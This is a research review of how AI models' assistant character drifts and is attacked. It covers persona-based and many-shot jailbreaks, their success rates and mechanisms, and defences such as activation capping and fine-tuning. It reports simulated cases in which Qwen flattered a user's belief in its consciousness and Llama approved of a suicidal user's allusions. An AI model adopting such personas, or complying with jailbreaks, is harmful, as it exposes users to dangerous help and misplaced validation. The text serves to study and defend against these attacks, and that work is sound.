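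The axis captures only part of the model's state. In ordinary chats, all the persona components together accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the reply.

Some of what the axis measures exists before post-training. The researchers ran the same responses through the base version of Gemma, which has had no chat training, and found nearly identical components. They also steered base models with the axis from the chat versions while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant end made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often and religious purposes less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant inherits much from helpful human characters in the pre-training text and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI.

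### Steering toward and away from the assistant

The first steering test used 50 roles near the assistant end of the axis, such as lawyer and debugger. Models normally play these roles while still describing themselves as an AI. When the researchers steered the models away from the assistant, all three became more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named Alibaba's laboratory, but under steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, while Llama took on human and nonhuman ones equally often. At extreme settings, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

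The second test used persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that tell a model to play a character who would help with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 combinations of character and question from an existing dataset that covers 44 categories of harm. The jailbreaks produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a character.

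Steering toward the assistant substantially reduced the harmful responses, and steering away increased them slightly. Refusals rose only slightly with steering toward the assistant, and only in some models. More often, the steered model answered the question in a harmless way. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses, the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism. This suggests that the axis is not mainly a refusal direction, although *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal.

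These experiments show that moving a model's activations along the axis can change which character it plays. They are weaker evidence that a persona prompt changes the character by moving activations along the same axis. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared personas set by prompting with personas set by steering. It found that the two methods change a model's activations differently, and that the same persona could be safe under one method and dangerous under the other.

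### Drift in therapy-like and philosophical chats

Lu and colleagues looked for drift that happens without a jailbreak, when the user hasn't asked the model to take on a different character. They simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. A frontier model played the user, with a brief backstory and a topic, and the target model received no system prompt. The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject, and repeated the whole set with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user.

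The target models stayed within the assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations. They moved far toward the other end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI, regardless of which model played the user. The coding result may not hold for much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* found drift in coding sessions with thousands of steps, although it assessed replies rather than activations.

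The model's position on the axis tended to be low after messages such as emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its experiences, and accusations that it was hiding behind its training. It tended to be high after practical questions and requests for edits. Requests for a particular authorial voice also lowered the position, so a low reading is not always a fault. The model may be writing a rougher, more ironic passage because the user asked for one.

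To see what determines a model's position on the axis, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the position of the model's next response from these embeddings. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change in position from the previous response. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where the model was before.

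The two figures don't fully establish this. The regression combined all four subjects, and embeddings of messages about grief and software are easy to tell apart. Much of the predictive power may therefore come from differences between kinds of conversation. Subtracting the position at the previous turn removes those differences. The change between turns also depends on the previous message, which the regression left out. A drift that built up gradually over a long emotional conversation could produce both figures.

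There is better evidence that the position can recover. In one conversation, the user's first message told Qwen to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen's position started far from the assistant. Questions about its fictional background moved the position further away, while ordinary requests for explanations moved it back. After enough of these requests, the position returned to the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

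### Position and harmful answers

To test whether leaving the assistant character is linked to harmful answers, the researchers generated 2,750 opening turns in which Qwen or another target model played one of the 275 roles and answered an innocuous question. They then paired each opening separately with each of 440 harmful questions. Leaving the character is not harmful in itself, but the further the first response was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model gave a harmful answer on the second turn, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

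With a correlation of that size, position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers, so the particular role also matters a great deal. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Responses near the assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. The axis is therefore better for recognising a safe state than for identifying which unusual characters are dangerous.

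Some of the simulated conversations went seriously wrong. In one, as the user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen moved from cautious answers to calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama presented itself as a distressed user's special companion and eventually responded with approval when the user alluded to suicide. In both, the model's position on the axis fell as the conversation went on. These are two examples with simulated users, so they show that such failures can occur but not how often.

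### Activation capping

Constant steering toward the assistant might prevent such failures, but Anthropic notes that it risks damaging the model's abilities. Lu and colleagues instead developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the position falls too low. At each token, it updates the activations *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

The vector *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, so the dot product *h* · *v* is the token's position on the axis. The threshold *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Suppose the position is 2 and the threshold is 5. Then *h* · *v* − *τ* is −3, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3*v* means adding 3*v*. This moves the position to 5 and leaves the part of *h* perpendicular to the axis unchanged. If the position is 7, the difference is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and *h* stays the same.

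Steering with the same vector would add a fixed amount at every token, whether or not the token needed it:

| Position before | After steering by +3 | After capping with a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 |

This kind of cap sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses the clearer term "floor" for a minimum and reserves "cap" for a maximum.

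Capping a single layer was not enough, so Lu and colleagues tried capping ranges of neighbouring layers at different thresholds. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of positions along the axis in a large set of earlier responses, some from the default assistant and some from other characters. They report that this is close to the assistant's typical position.

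With these settings, harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary of the research puts the drop at roughly 50%. Performance held up on four tests of other abilities: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8k for mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly. The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills.

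If jailbreaks succeed between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, a 60% cut is large but still leaves a success rate of about 26% to 35%, far above the rate without a jailbreak. The researchers also chose the capping settings based on results from these same tests, so capping may work less well on new attacks.

They also replayed the troubling conversations with capping switched on. Qwen now answered cautiously when asked about its consciousness, and Llama responded to signs of serious distress by encouraging the user to reach out to other people. Keeping the user's messages the same isolates the effect of capping, but it is somewhat artificial, because a real user would have reacted to the new replies and the conversation might have gone differently.

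### Replication and other languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris reported a partial replication in Qwen3-32B in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026). They rebuilt the English axis from only 30 roles and 50 questions, and its cosine similarity to the published axis was 0.964. Two independent runs of their procedure agreed about equally well, at 0.969. The measurement is therefore reproducible in this model and doesn't depend on the full list of roles.

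They then translated the prompts and extracted a separate axis in each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and was generally higher for languages with more text on the web. Noise doesn't seem to explain the low values, since two independent Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886 to each other. But nobody checked the machine translations by hand, and poor translations could explain some of the gap.

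These differences create a problem for capping. At the layers Lu and colleagues had chosen, Qwen's average default state was above the English threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages. In those languages, capping would alter the model's ordinary behaviour as well as its departures from it. Anyone using the method on multilingual conversations would probably have to set a separate threshold for each language.

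Steering worked across languages, at least against one well-known jailbreak that assigns the model an immoral character. Yoo and colleagues combined this jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. The rate of useful help fell from 51.1% to 22.9% when they steered strongly toward the assistant and rose to 57.7% when they steered away. Steering away along a language's own axis increased the harm by only 2.1 percentage points more, on average, than steering away along the English axis.

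### One scale for several changes

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that a low position on the Assistant Axis always means the model has lost its assistant character. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, each active on particular kinds of text. In the small model Gemma-3-4B, they compared the default assistant with four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote.

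The personas kept many of the assistant's features. One, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and all four personas. The story characters mostly lacked such features. The personas also had features for what Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes from inside a character instead of describing how it would portray one. Suppressing two of these features brought back the assistant's usual manner.

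A persona may thus combine the assistant's traits with immersion and some material of its own. The Assistant Axis reduces this mix to one number, so the same low reading could come from weaker assistant traits or from stronger immersion. That may help explain why the angel and the demon have similar positions but behave so differently. Lu and colleagues think a single linear direction is unlikely to capture the whole character.

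### Reasoning models

The original experiments did not include a model that was reasoning. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 have no reasoning training, and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Written reasoning might help a model return to its assistant character before it answers, or the extra text might reinforce a drift that has already begun.

Later work by Zeng and colleagues tested other directions, persona vectors for 19 general traits, in Qwen3-8B and the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. Steering could strengthen 16 of the traits in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b, which either already showed the others or resisted them. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any examples of an evil character, the researchers took that vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. The vector worked, although some refusals remained and appeared in the model's written reasoning.

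This suggests that some reasoning models have a more firmly fixed character, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to reasoning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* applied caps and floors to every reasoning token to stop models from exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. It therefore shows that caps and floors can be used during reasoning, but not that the Assistant Axis would be useful there.

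### Drift without a misread role

Persona-based jailbreaks are hard to explain by role confusion. They openly ask for another character in system or user text, and that text is correctly labeled. Role probes go wrong mostly when style and label disagree, as when a web page sounds like a user. In these jailbreaks, the user text sounds like a user, and the system message is in its usual place at the start of the conversation. Lu and colleagues didn't run role probes, but the model has no obvious reason to mistake the source of either text.

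Correctly identifying the speaker also wouldn't stop the attack. A system message has the authority to assign a persona, so a model that identified the message correctly would have good reason to play the part. Its mistake is letting the part override its usual limits on what it will help with. Correct identification wouldn't help in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations either, because every message there already comes from the speaker named in its label.

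Someone who favours a common cause could reply that the model identifies the speaker correctly, but the user's words affect its own state too much. The strong link between the latest message and the next response's position fits this reading. So does Danilov and colleagues' finding that Gemma sometimes became theatrical when users expressed strong emotions, although nobody had asked for role-play. One immersion feature was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant samples and in up to 23% of those where the user expressed stress. Llama-3.1-8B entered the same mode more gradually, over several turns. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that editing only the activations at the start of the assistant's turn could restore refusals under role-play, so the prompt's influence is present before the reply begins.

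A good assistant has to adapt to what users write, answering a grieving person differently from a programmer, and some movement along the axis may reflect this. An appropriate change of tone is hard to separate from a change of character, and knowing that a message came from the user doesn't help, since user messages can cause both. A stronger role encoding would help only if the model also learned to respond to the user's emotional state without treating it as a cue for its own character.

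The label that opens the assistant's message seems to help activate the model's helpful character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes a feature in GPT-4o whose activity fell sharply in models that had become broadly malicious after training on bad advice. Restoring it reduced those models' misaligned answers to below 1%. In chats, the feature was most active on the label's last token. A model that represented the label weakly might therefore activate the helpful character less reliably. But the label is also present at every turn of a conversation that drifts, so it is not enough on its own to keep the character stable.

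In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same dialogues from the user's perspective and from the assistant's, then took the difference between the average activations. Steering toward the user's side made the model's messages shorter and less formal. The user direction pointed modestly away from most of 20 assistant traits, such as cooperative and accommodating, so speaking as a user only partly overlaps with lacking the assistant's traits. Since this direction concerns the perspective from which the model writes, it may differ from the one that represents who wrote a piece of text. Comparing a role probe's directions with the Assistant Axis in the same model would be a more direct test.

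Capping applies the same threshold to the user's tokens and the assistant's, and it still reduced harmful responses and steadied the replayed conversations. A developer can therefore make the character more stable without improving the role encoding. Lu and colleagues did not test the axis during a prompt injection, so it is still unknown whether improving the role encoding would make the character more stable, or whether a hijacked agent's position on the axis would look normal, as predicted.

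## Many-shot attacks and the false assistant in the prompt

A many-shot attack places a real request after invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, and the model tends to answer as that assistant would. Role confusion and an unstable character are most likely to occur together in this kind of attack, because the attacker fakes the assistant's earlier turns and the model's behaviour changes to match them.

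### How the attack grows with length

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, soon after developers made very long prompts possible. They had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of compliant answers to harmful questions, then shuffled the answers and formatted them as one long dialogue. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models they compared, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give the harmful answer to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

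The effect grows along a power law:

−E[log *P*(harmful response | *n* examples)] = *C n*^(−*α*) + *K*

The left side is the negative log-probability of the harmful response, averaged over many requests, so it falls as the response becomes more likely. Suppose *C* is 8, *α* is 0.5 and *K* is 0. With 4 examples the left side is 4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. With 16 examples it is 2, or about 14%, and with 64 it is 1, or about 37%.

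When *K* is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The intercept reflects how unlikely the harmful response is to begin with, and the slope reflects how fast the model learns from further examples. Ordinary post-training raised the intercept but did not flatten the slope. Training Claude models directly on attacks of up to ten examples had the same result. An attacker would therefore need a longer prompt, but a long enough one would still work.

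Anil and colleagues found similar power laws for harmless tasks such as trivia questions, and they suspect that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, it would be hard to prevent the attack without also damaging in-context learning, which is useful. Larger models also learned faster from the examples.

### Recent models

Those results come from 2023 models, and developers have since responded. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), an attack study on GPT-5.4, concludes that frontier models now resist plain harmful examples in the prompt, but that attackers can still succeed by disguising the structure of the task. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), prompts with 256 examples succeeded on none of 130 harmful requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's safety filters rejected those prompts before they reached the model, so the result is little evidence of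 how firmly the model itself holds its character.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested several models that accept images as well as text, including the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, and found that attacks still became more successful as the number of harmful examples rose. The text-only attack from 2024 probably works poorly against leading commercial products today, but it is still useful for experiments because researchers can vary the labels, the content and the number of examples separately.

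### Genuine and invented labels

A company that hosts a model can strip real role labels from user input, forcing an attacker to make up replacements. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tested how much this weakens the attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They gave the invented exchanges either the model's real user and assistant labels or random but plausible-looking substitutes. With the substitutes, the whole dialogue was formally part of the user's message.

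Three of the datasets contained harmful questions with compliant answers. The fourth contained ordinary questions that the assistant answered with insults. Ackerman and Panickssery built 100 attacks from each dataset, with up to 48 examples per attack (28 in one dataset), and had two other models judge whether the final reply was appropriate. The table gives the average of the two models' judgments.

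| Dataset | Appropriate replies, genuine labels | Appropriate replies, invented labels | Genuine labels, after fine-tuning | Invented labels, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful questions 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Replacing the labels, while keeping the words of the invented exchanges the same, stopped the jailbreaks on harmful questions. The labels are therefore a cause of the attack's success in this model.

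How they cause it is less clear. The model may have recognised the invented assistant's lines as the user's text and given them less weight, or it may not have recognised a dialogue at all. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small model resisted partly because it couldn't parse unfamiliar labels, and they expect invented labels to protect larger models less.

The results for insults were different. Invented labels made insulting replies less likely overall, but the model learned from additional examples just as fast, with a slope of −0.013 for either kind of label. With only four examples, the share of appropriate replies was almost the same with genuine labels (58%) as with invented ones (about 55%). The labels may have mattered less here because a model can pick up an insulting tone without working out who is speaking.

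This also helps resolve an apparent conflict between the two studies. Anil and colleagues tried swapping the user and assistant labels, replacing them with "Question" and "Answer", and translating the dialogue into another language. None of these changes substantially altered the slope, and they seemed to make the attack slightly stronger. Ackerman and Panickssery present their result as contradicting this. But Anil and colleagues ran their test on insults, where the two studies agree about the slope. They disagree only about whether unfamiliar labels help or hinder the attacker overall, and the models differ enough in size and training to explain that.

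Role confusion does not explain the harmful-question results well in one respect. Role probes had classified text in an assistant's style as assistant text even under a tool label. If style outweighed labels here too, the invented replies should have kept much of their influence after losing their genuine labels, but they lost nearly all of it. The attack worked when the false replies carried real assistant labels, and a model that represented those replies as assistant text was using the labels correctly.

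### What fine-tuning changed

Ackerman and Panickssery then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant recovering and giving a proper reply. Half of these attacks used genuine labels and half used invented ones. The rest of the examples were normal conversations and number sequences, included to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

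Jailbreaks almost disappeared, even on the two sets of harmful questions that had supplied no training examples. The slope also flattened, which Anil and colleagues had not achieved. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented labels in their training data, without which the model did not generalise. They also trained on attacks of up to 65 examples instead of ten, which may have helped. Some slope remained on the first dataset, and they estimate that jailbreaks would return at roughly 256 examples, about four times what fits in the model's context window.

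The fine-tuned model resisted even when every false reply had a genuine assistant label, so the label gave no clue that anything was wrong. Learning to read labels better therefore cannot fully explain its resistance. The model must have learned to rely on something else, perhaps the contrast between the examples and its trained behaviour, or to give less weight to bad examples whoever wrote them. It could still learn a new task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before fine-tuning. In long ordinary conversations, though, the judges more often preferred the original model's replies.

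Some failed experiments in the appendix bear more directly on role encoding. The researchers tried to strengthen the model's representation of who had written each token by adding vectors to its activations. One vector came from earlier work on how a model recognises its own text, and others came from the difference between user and assistant labels or between the texts inside them. Small vectors had no effect, and large ones disrupted the model's normal use of context along with the attack.

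They also gave the user and the assistant separate artificial vectors and trained the model to use them. The model learned to pick out the assistant's tokens perfectly, but this did not help it resist many-shot attacks at all. The result shows that a model can have information about authorship that doesn't affect how it behaves, although an artificial vector may be a poor substitute for a role signal that develops during training.

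### Character inference

Many-shot attacks might also work by shifting the model's estimate of the assistant's character, without the model mistaking anyone's identity. Marks and colleagues argue that training examples can shift this estimate, and examples in a prompt might do the same. If a prompt contains fifty rude answers from an assistant, the model may infer that the assistant in this conversation is rude and produce more rude answers.

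Bayes' rule gives this idea a mathematical form. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, trained models to suppress a behaviour and then used examples in the prompt to bring it back. A law based on Bayesian inference accurately predicted the conditions under which the behaviour returned.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, added steering to the same framework. Let *c* be a target persona, such as a psychopathic one, and let *o* be the odds of that persona given the prompt, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Their formula is:

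log *o* = *a* · *m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

The constant *b* is the log-odds before any examples, which is strongly negative for a persona that post-training has suppressed. *N* is the number of examples, and *γ* sets how much evidence they supply. The exponent makes each example count for a little less than the one before. Its *α* is not the exponent in the power law of Anil and colleagues. *m* is the strength of steering toward the persona, and *a* is the effect of one unit of steering. The probability of the persona is *o*/(1 + *o*), so log-odds of 0 mean 50%. One intermediate equation in the paper has its signs reversed, which would make examples reduce the probability, but the final formula is consistent with the definition of the odds.

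Suppose *b* is −6, *γ* is 1.5, *α* is 0.5 and *a* is 1. The evidence from *N* examples is then 1.5 times the square root of *N*, so sixteen examples supply 6 units and cancel the prior. Steering away from the persona with *m* = −3 lowers the starting point to −9.

| Examples | Evidence | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, *m* = −3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −9 | 0.01% |
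| 4 | 3 | −3 | 5% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 6 | 0 | 50% | −3 | 5% |
| 36 | 9 | 3 | 95% | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 12 | 6 | 99.8% | 3 | 95% |

Although the evidence accumulates steadily, the probability barely changes at first and then rises steeply. Steering delays the steep rise, from 16 examples to 36, but does not prevent it. If steering toward the assistant, as Lu and colleagues did along the Assistant Axis, works the same way, a long enough prompt would also overcome a fixed amount of it.

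Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples and five personas, three of them harmful. Each example was a properly formatted exchange in which the user asked whether the assistant would make a certain statement and it answered yes or no. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which each persona took over, with a correlation of 0.97.

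These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the formula has four adjustable constants and the held-out cases differed from the fitted ones only in steering strength. The formula also worked for a task that involved no character, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial sentences. It therefore describes how a model settles on a pattern, but does not establish whether that pattern is a character or just a way of answering one type of question.

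### Is it a character that the model infers?

If the model infers a character, misbehaviour in the examples should spread to topics the examples don't cover. Anil and colleagues put examples from other categories of harm before requests about deception. Varied examples worked about as well as examples of deception would have, but examples of discrimination alone did not work. Perhaps helping with many kinds of harm implies a generally permissive assistant, while helping with only one kind could reflect a narrower fault. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work by Afonin and colleagues in which even narrow examples in a prompt could make models broadly misaligned, so variety may not always be necessary.

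Zhang and colleagues express the same idea as a running total of log-odds. Harmful examples raise the log-odds of a harmful mode, harmless ones lower them, and similar examples count for less because they repeat the same evidence. When they grouped the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B under different prompts, two clusters fitted better than one, three or four. They take this as support for a safe mode and a harmful mode. However, the prompts contained two kinds of example, so the clusters may partly reflect the content of the prompts.

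Two defences that Anil and colleagues tried also fit this account, though one needs an extra assumption. Placing examples of refusals before a 205-example attack reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%, as one would expect if a few refusals have to outweigh a couple of hundred harmful replies. Adding a short written warning about jailbreaks reduced it to 2%, which a simple count of examples cannot explain. The warning may have led the model to treat the dialogue as staged, in which case the assistant's bad behaviour there would be little evidence about the real assistant.

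Character inference could also explain why insults were the most effective examples in the label experiment. Insulting someone over an ordinary question reveals more about an assistant's character than answering a harmful question, which is at least what the user asked for. The simpler explanation is that insults are easy to imitate and safety training concentrates on dangerous requests. The experiment's results are consistent with both explanations.

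### Persona cues in the user's own text

Role labels matter less when the evidence comes openly from the user. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assigned each model a personality in the system prompt, such as that of a highly agreeable tutor. They then added a single user message containing a series of personality questions, with answers that all pointed to the opposite traits, but no instruction to change. Afterwards the model took a standard personality test with different questions.

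The score runs from 0, for no shift in the intended direction, to 100, for a complete move from one extreme to the other. On one common test it reached 96 for DeepSeek-V3, 90 for GPT-4o and 82 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The lowest score was 45, for a model fine-tuned to play fixed characters. Unrelated filler text produced scores below 7 on every model.

Further tests on four models showed that the content of the answers mattered most. Random answers to the same questions reduced the shift to between 10% and 40%, and answers about a related but different trait reduced it to at most 10%. Sandhan and colleagues argue that the effect differs from ordinary in-context learning, since arbitrary context doesn't produce it. But arbitrary context contains no evidence about personality, so an account based on evidence would predict the same failures.

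The cues were correctly labelled as user text, and the personality still reversed. That favours character inference, with some reservations. The answers in the user's message resemble answers the models might have given to a questionnaire, so the models may have represented them as their own, and nobody ran a role probe to check. The models may also have read the message as a user's description of how they should behave, which is closer to an instruction. Finally, the personality came from a system prompt, so the result shows that an assigned persona is easy to displace, but the default assistant character may not be.

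### Length without bad examples

Some many-shot attacks may work because the prompt is long, not because they confuse the model about who is speaking or change its character. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material before a harmful request. On Llama 3.1 models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless placeholder text. The length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples in it.

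Meaningless text contains no false assistant that the model could mistake for the real one and no evidence of a bad character. A prompt's length alone may weaken the effect of safety training. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found something similar in agents, whose refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the context grew, though some models refused more often.

The finding is limited because Kim and colleagues ran their main comparisons with an opening instruction that already pushed the model toward harmful answers. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted. Length may therefore have helped an existing jailbreak succeed without giving the model a new character. This would also explain why filler had so little effect in the personality experiment, where a shift required cues that pointed in a particular direction. Any many-shot experiment still needs a control with harmless text of the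 same length, and a rising success rate alone is weak evidence for either role confusion or character inference.

### Separating the two accounts

Both accounts predict that genuine assistant labels strengthen the attack. Under role confusion, the label helps the model mistake the false replies for its own. Under character inference, a reply labelled as coming from this conversation's assistant is better evidence about the assistant than a transcript quoted by a user. Ackerman and Panickssery's main result therefore does not favour either account.

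The yes-or-no experiments are more informative because a one-word answer has almost no style to misread, and the chat format assigned it to the assistant. The model identified the speaker as well as its input allowed and still adopted the persona. Translating a dialogue changes most of its stylistic cues, but it left the learning rate for insults intact. Swapping the labels, which put the misbehaviour under the user's name in the examples, also left that rate intact. Many-shot attacks can evidently succeed without role confusion in the strict sense.

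Role confusion also predicts that text loses its influence once the model recognises it as foreign. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They found harmless either-or questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text that argued for the other option and was labelled as the assistant's. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference, and separately asked it whether it had written the text.

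When the inserted text was the beginning of its answer, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway in 28% of cases. It never identified its own text as foreign. Across models and conditions, detecting insertions was almost uncorrelated with resisting them (0.08). A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model noticed the insertion, and a mismatch with the model's preferences mainly affected whether it stopped following the insertion.

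This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a text influences a model because the model misjudges who wrote it. The 28% figure probably overstates the point, because the insertion stopped mid-sentence and a model has to finish the sentence somehow. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, the model detected it and still complied in only 4% of cases. More often, in 28% of cases, the model went back to its own preference without identifying the reply as foreign.

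Role confusion may still contribute to attacks that place false exchanges inside a user's message or a web page. Ye and colleagues list as an open question whether it explains attacks beyond the two kinds they tested. Running a role probe on the false replies as their number grows would help answer this. If the probe classifies the replies as user text throughout and the model's behavior still changes, character inference is the better explanation.

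The two processes may also depend on each other. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had a model answer as different characters and asked each one whether it had written a given text. Across ten personas, the more a text surprised the default assistant relative to the persona that wrote it, the less likely the assistant was to claim it (a correlation of −0.88). The study proposes that the model judges authorship by asking which character would have written the text. If so, a prompt that changes the model's estimate of its own character could also change which words it recognises as its own, and the two accounts would be hard to separate even with a probe.

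## Character drift in long sessions with correct role labels

A coding agent that works with one person for days builds up a history as long as any many-shot prompt, but with no forged turns. If the agent's character still shifts, forgery can't be the cause. *ContextEcho* tests for such shifts in 57 real sessions that 29 people donated from their work with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The longest session has 2,484 user turns.

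### Questions to a copy of the conversation

To avoid altering the session by asking the agent about itself, the researchers copied the conversation at a chosen point, asked one question in the copy and then discarded the copy. They wrote 25 questions and based their main results on five about coding, such as which programming language the model likes best and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs.

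Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 without seeing the preceding conversation. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences and then compared programming languages on practical grounds could score 3. One that simply chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant" scored 0.

Any long prompt might affect the answers, whatever it contains. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and the same arrangement of turns. The drift gap for a model *M* at point *t* in the session is the average difference between the two scores:

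Δ(*t*, *M*) = (1/|*P*|) Σₚ [*J*(*p*, filler) − *J*(*p*, session)]

*P* is the set of questions, and *J* is the model's average score on question *p* after the filler or after the real session. A positive gap means the session made the model sound less like the cautious assistant. Averaged over twelve points in one session, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after the filler and 1.40 after the real session, so its drift gap was 0.83.

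### How far models drift, and how soon

The researchers compared 23 models on a single Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps, where a step is any message from the user or the agent. Seventeen models lost at least 0.30 points. Among the 22 models tested at all twelve points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B, which became slightly more cautious, to 0.83 for Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. The developer is a weak predictor of the gap, since Anthropic made both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1, which had a gap of −0.05. Later tests on ten sessions found the same spread among newer models, with gaps of 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

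The size of a small gap depends on the judge. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, Sonnet 5's average gap across all 57 sessions was 0.165, but five judge models disagreed on whether that average was even positive. They agreed more on the ranking, and all five placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

The claim that nobody forged anything needs qualifying, because the replies in the main session came from Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the other models were therefore reading another model's words under their own assistant label, and some of their drift may be imitation of Claude. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.63 on the same session, which suggests that a model can also drift on its own words, but *ContextEcho* did not test each model on a session of its own.

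To find out when the drift begins, the researchers measured more often early in the main session, collecting 25 answers per model at each point.

| Steps into the session | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
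| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by about 0.4 either way, but three of the four models had clearly drifted by step 25, and Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after a single message. They changed little after that. In the larger set of sessions, the gap shrank slightly over time. The models usually received only about 30,000 characters of history, which could hide slow drift, but the pattern was the same when they received complete histories.

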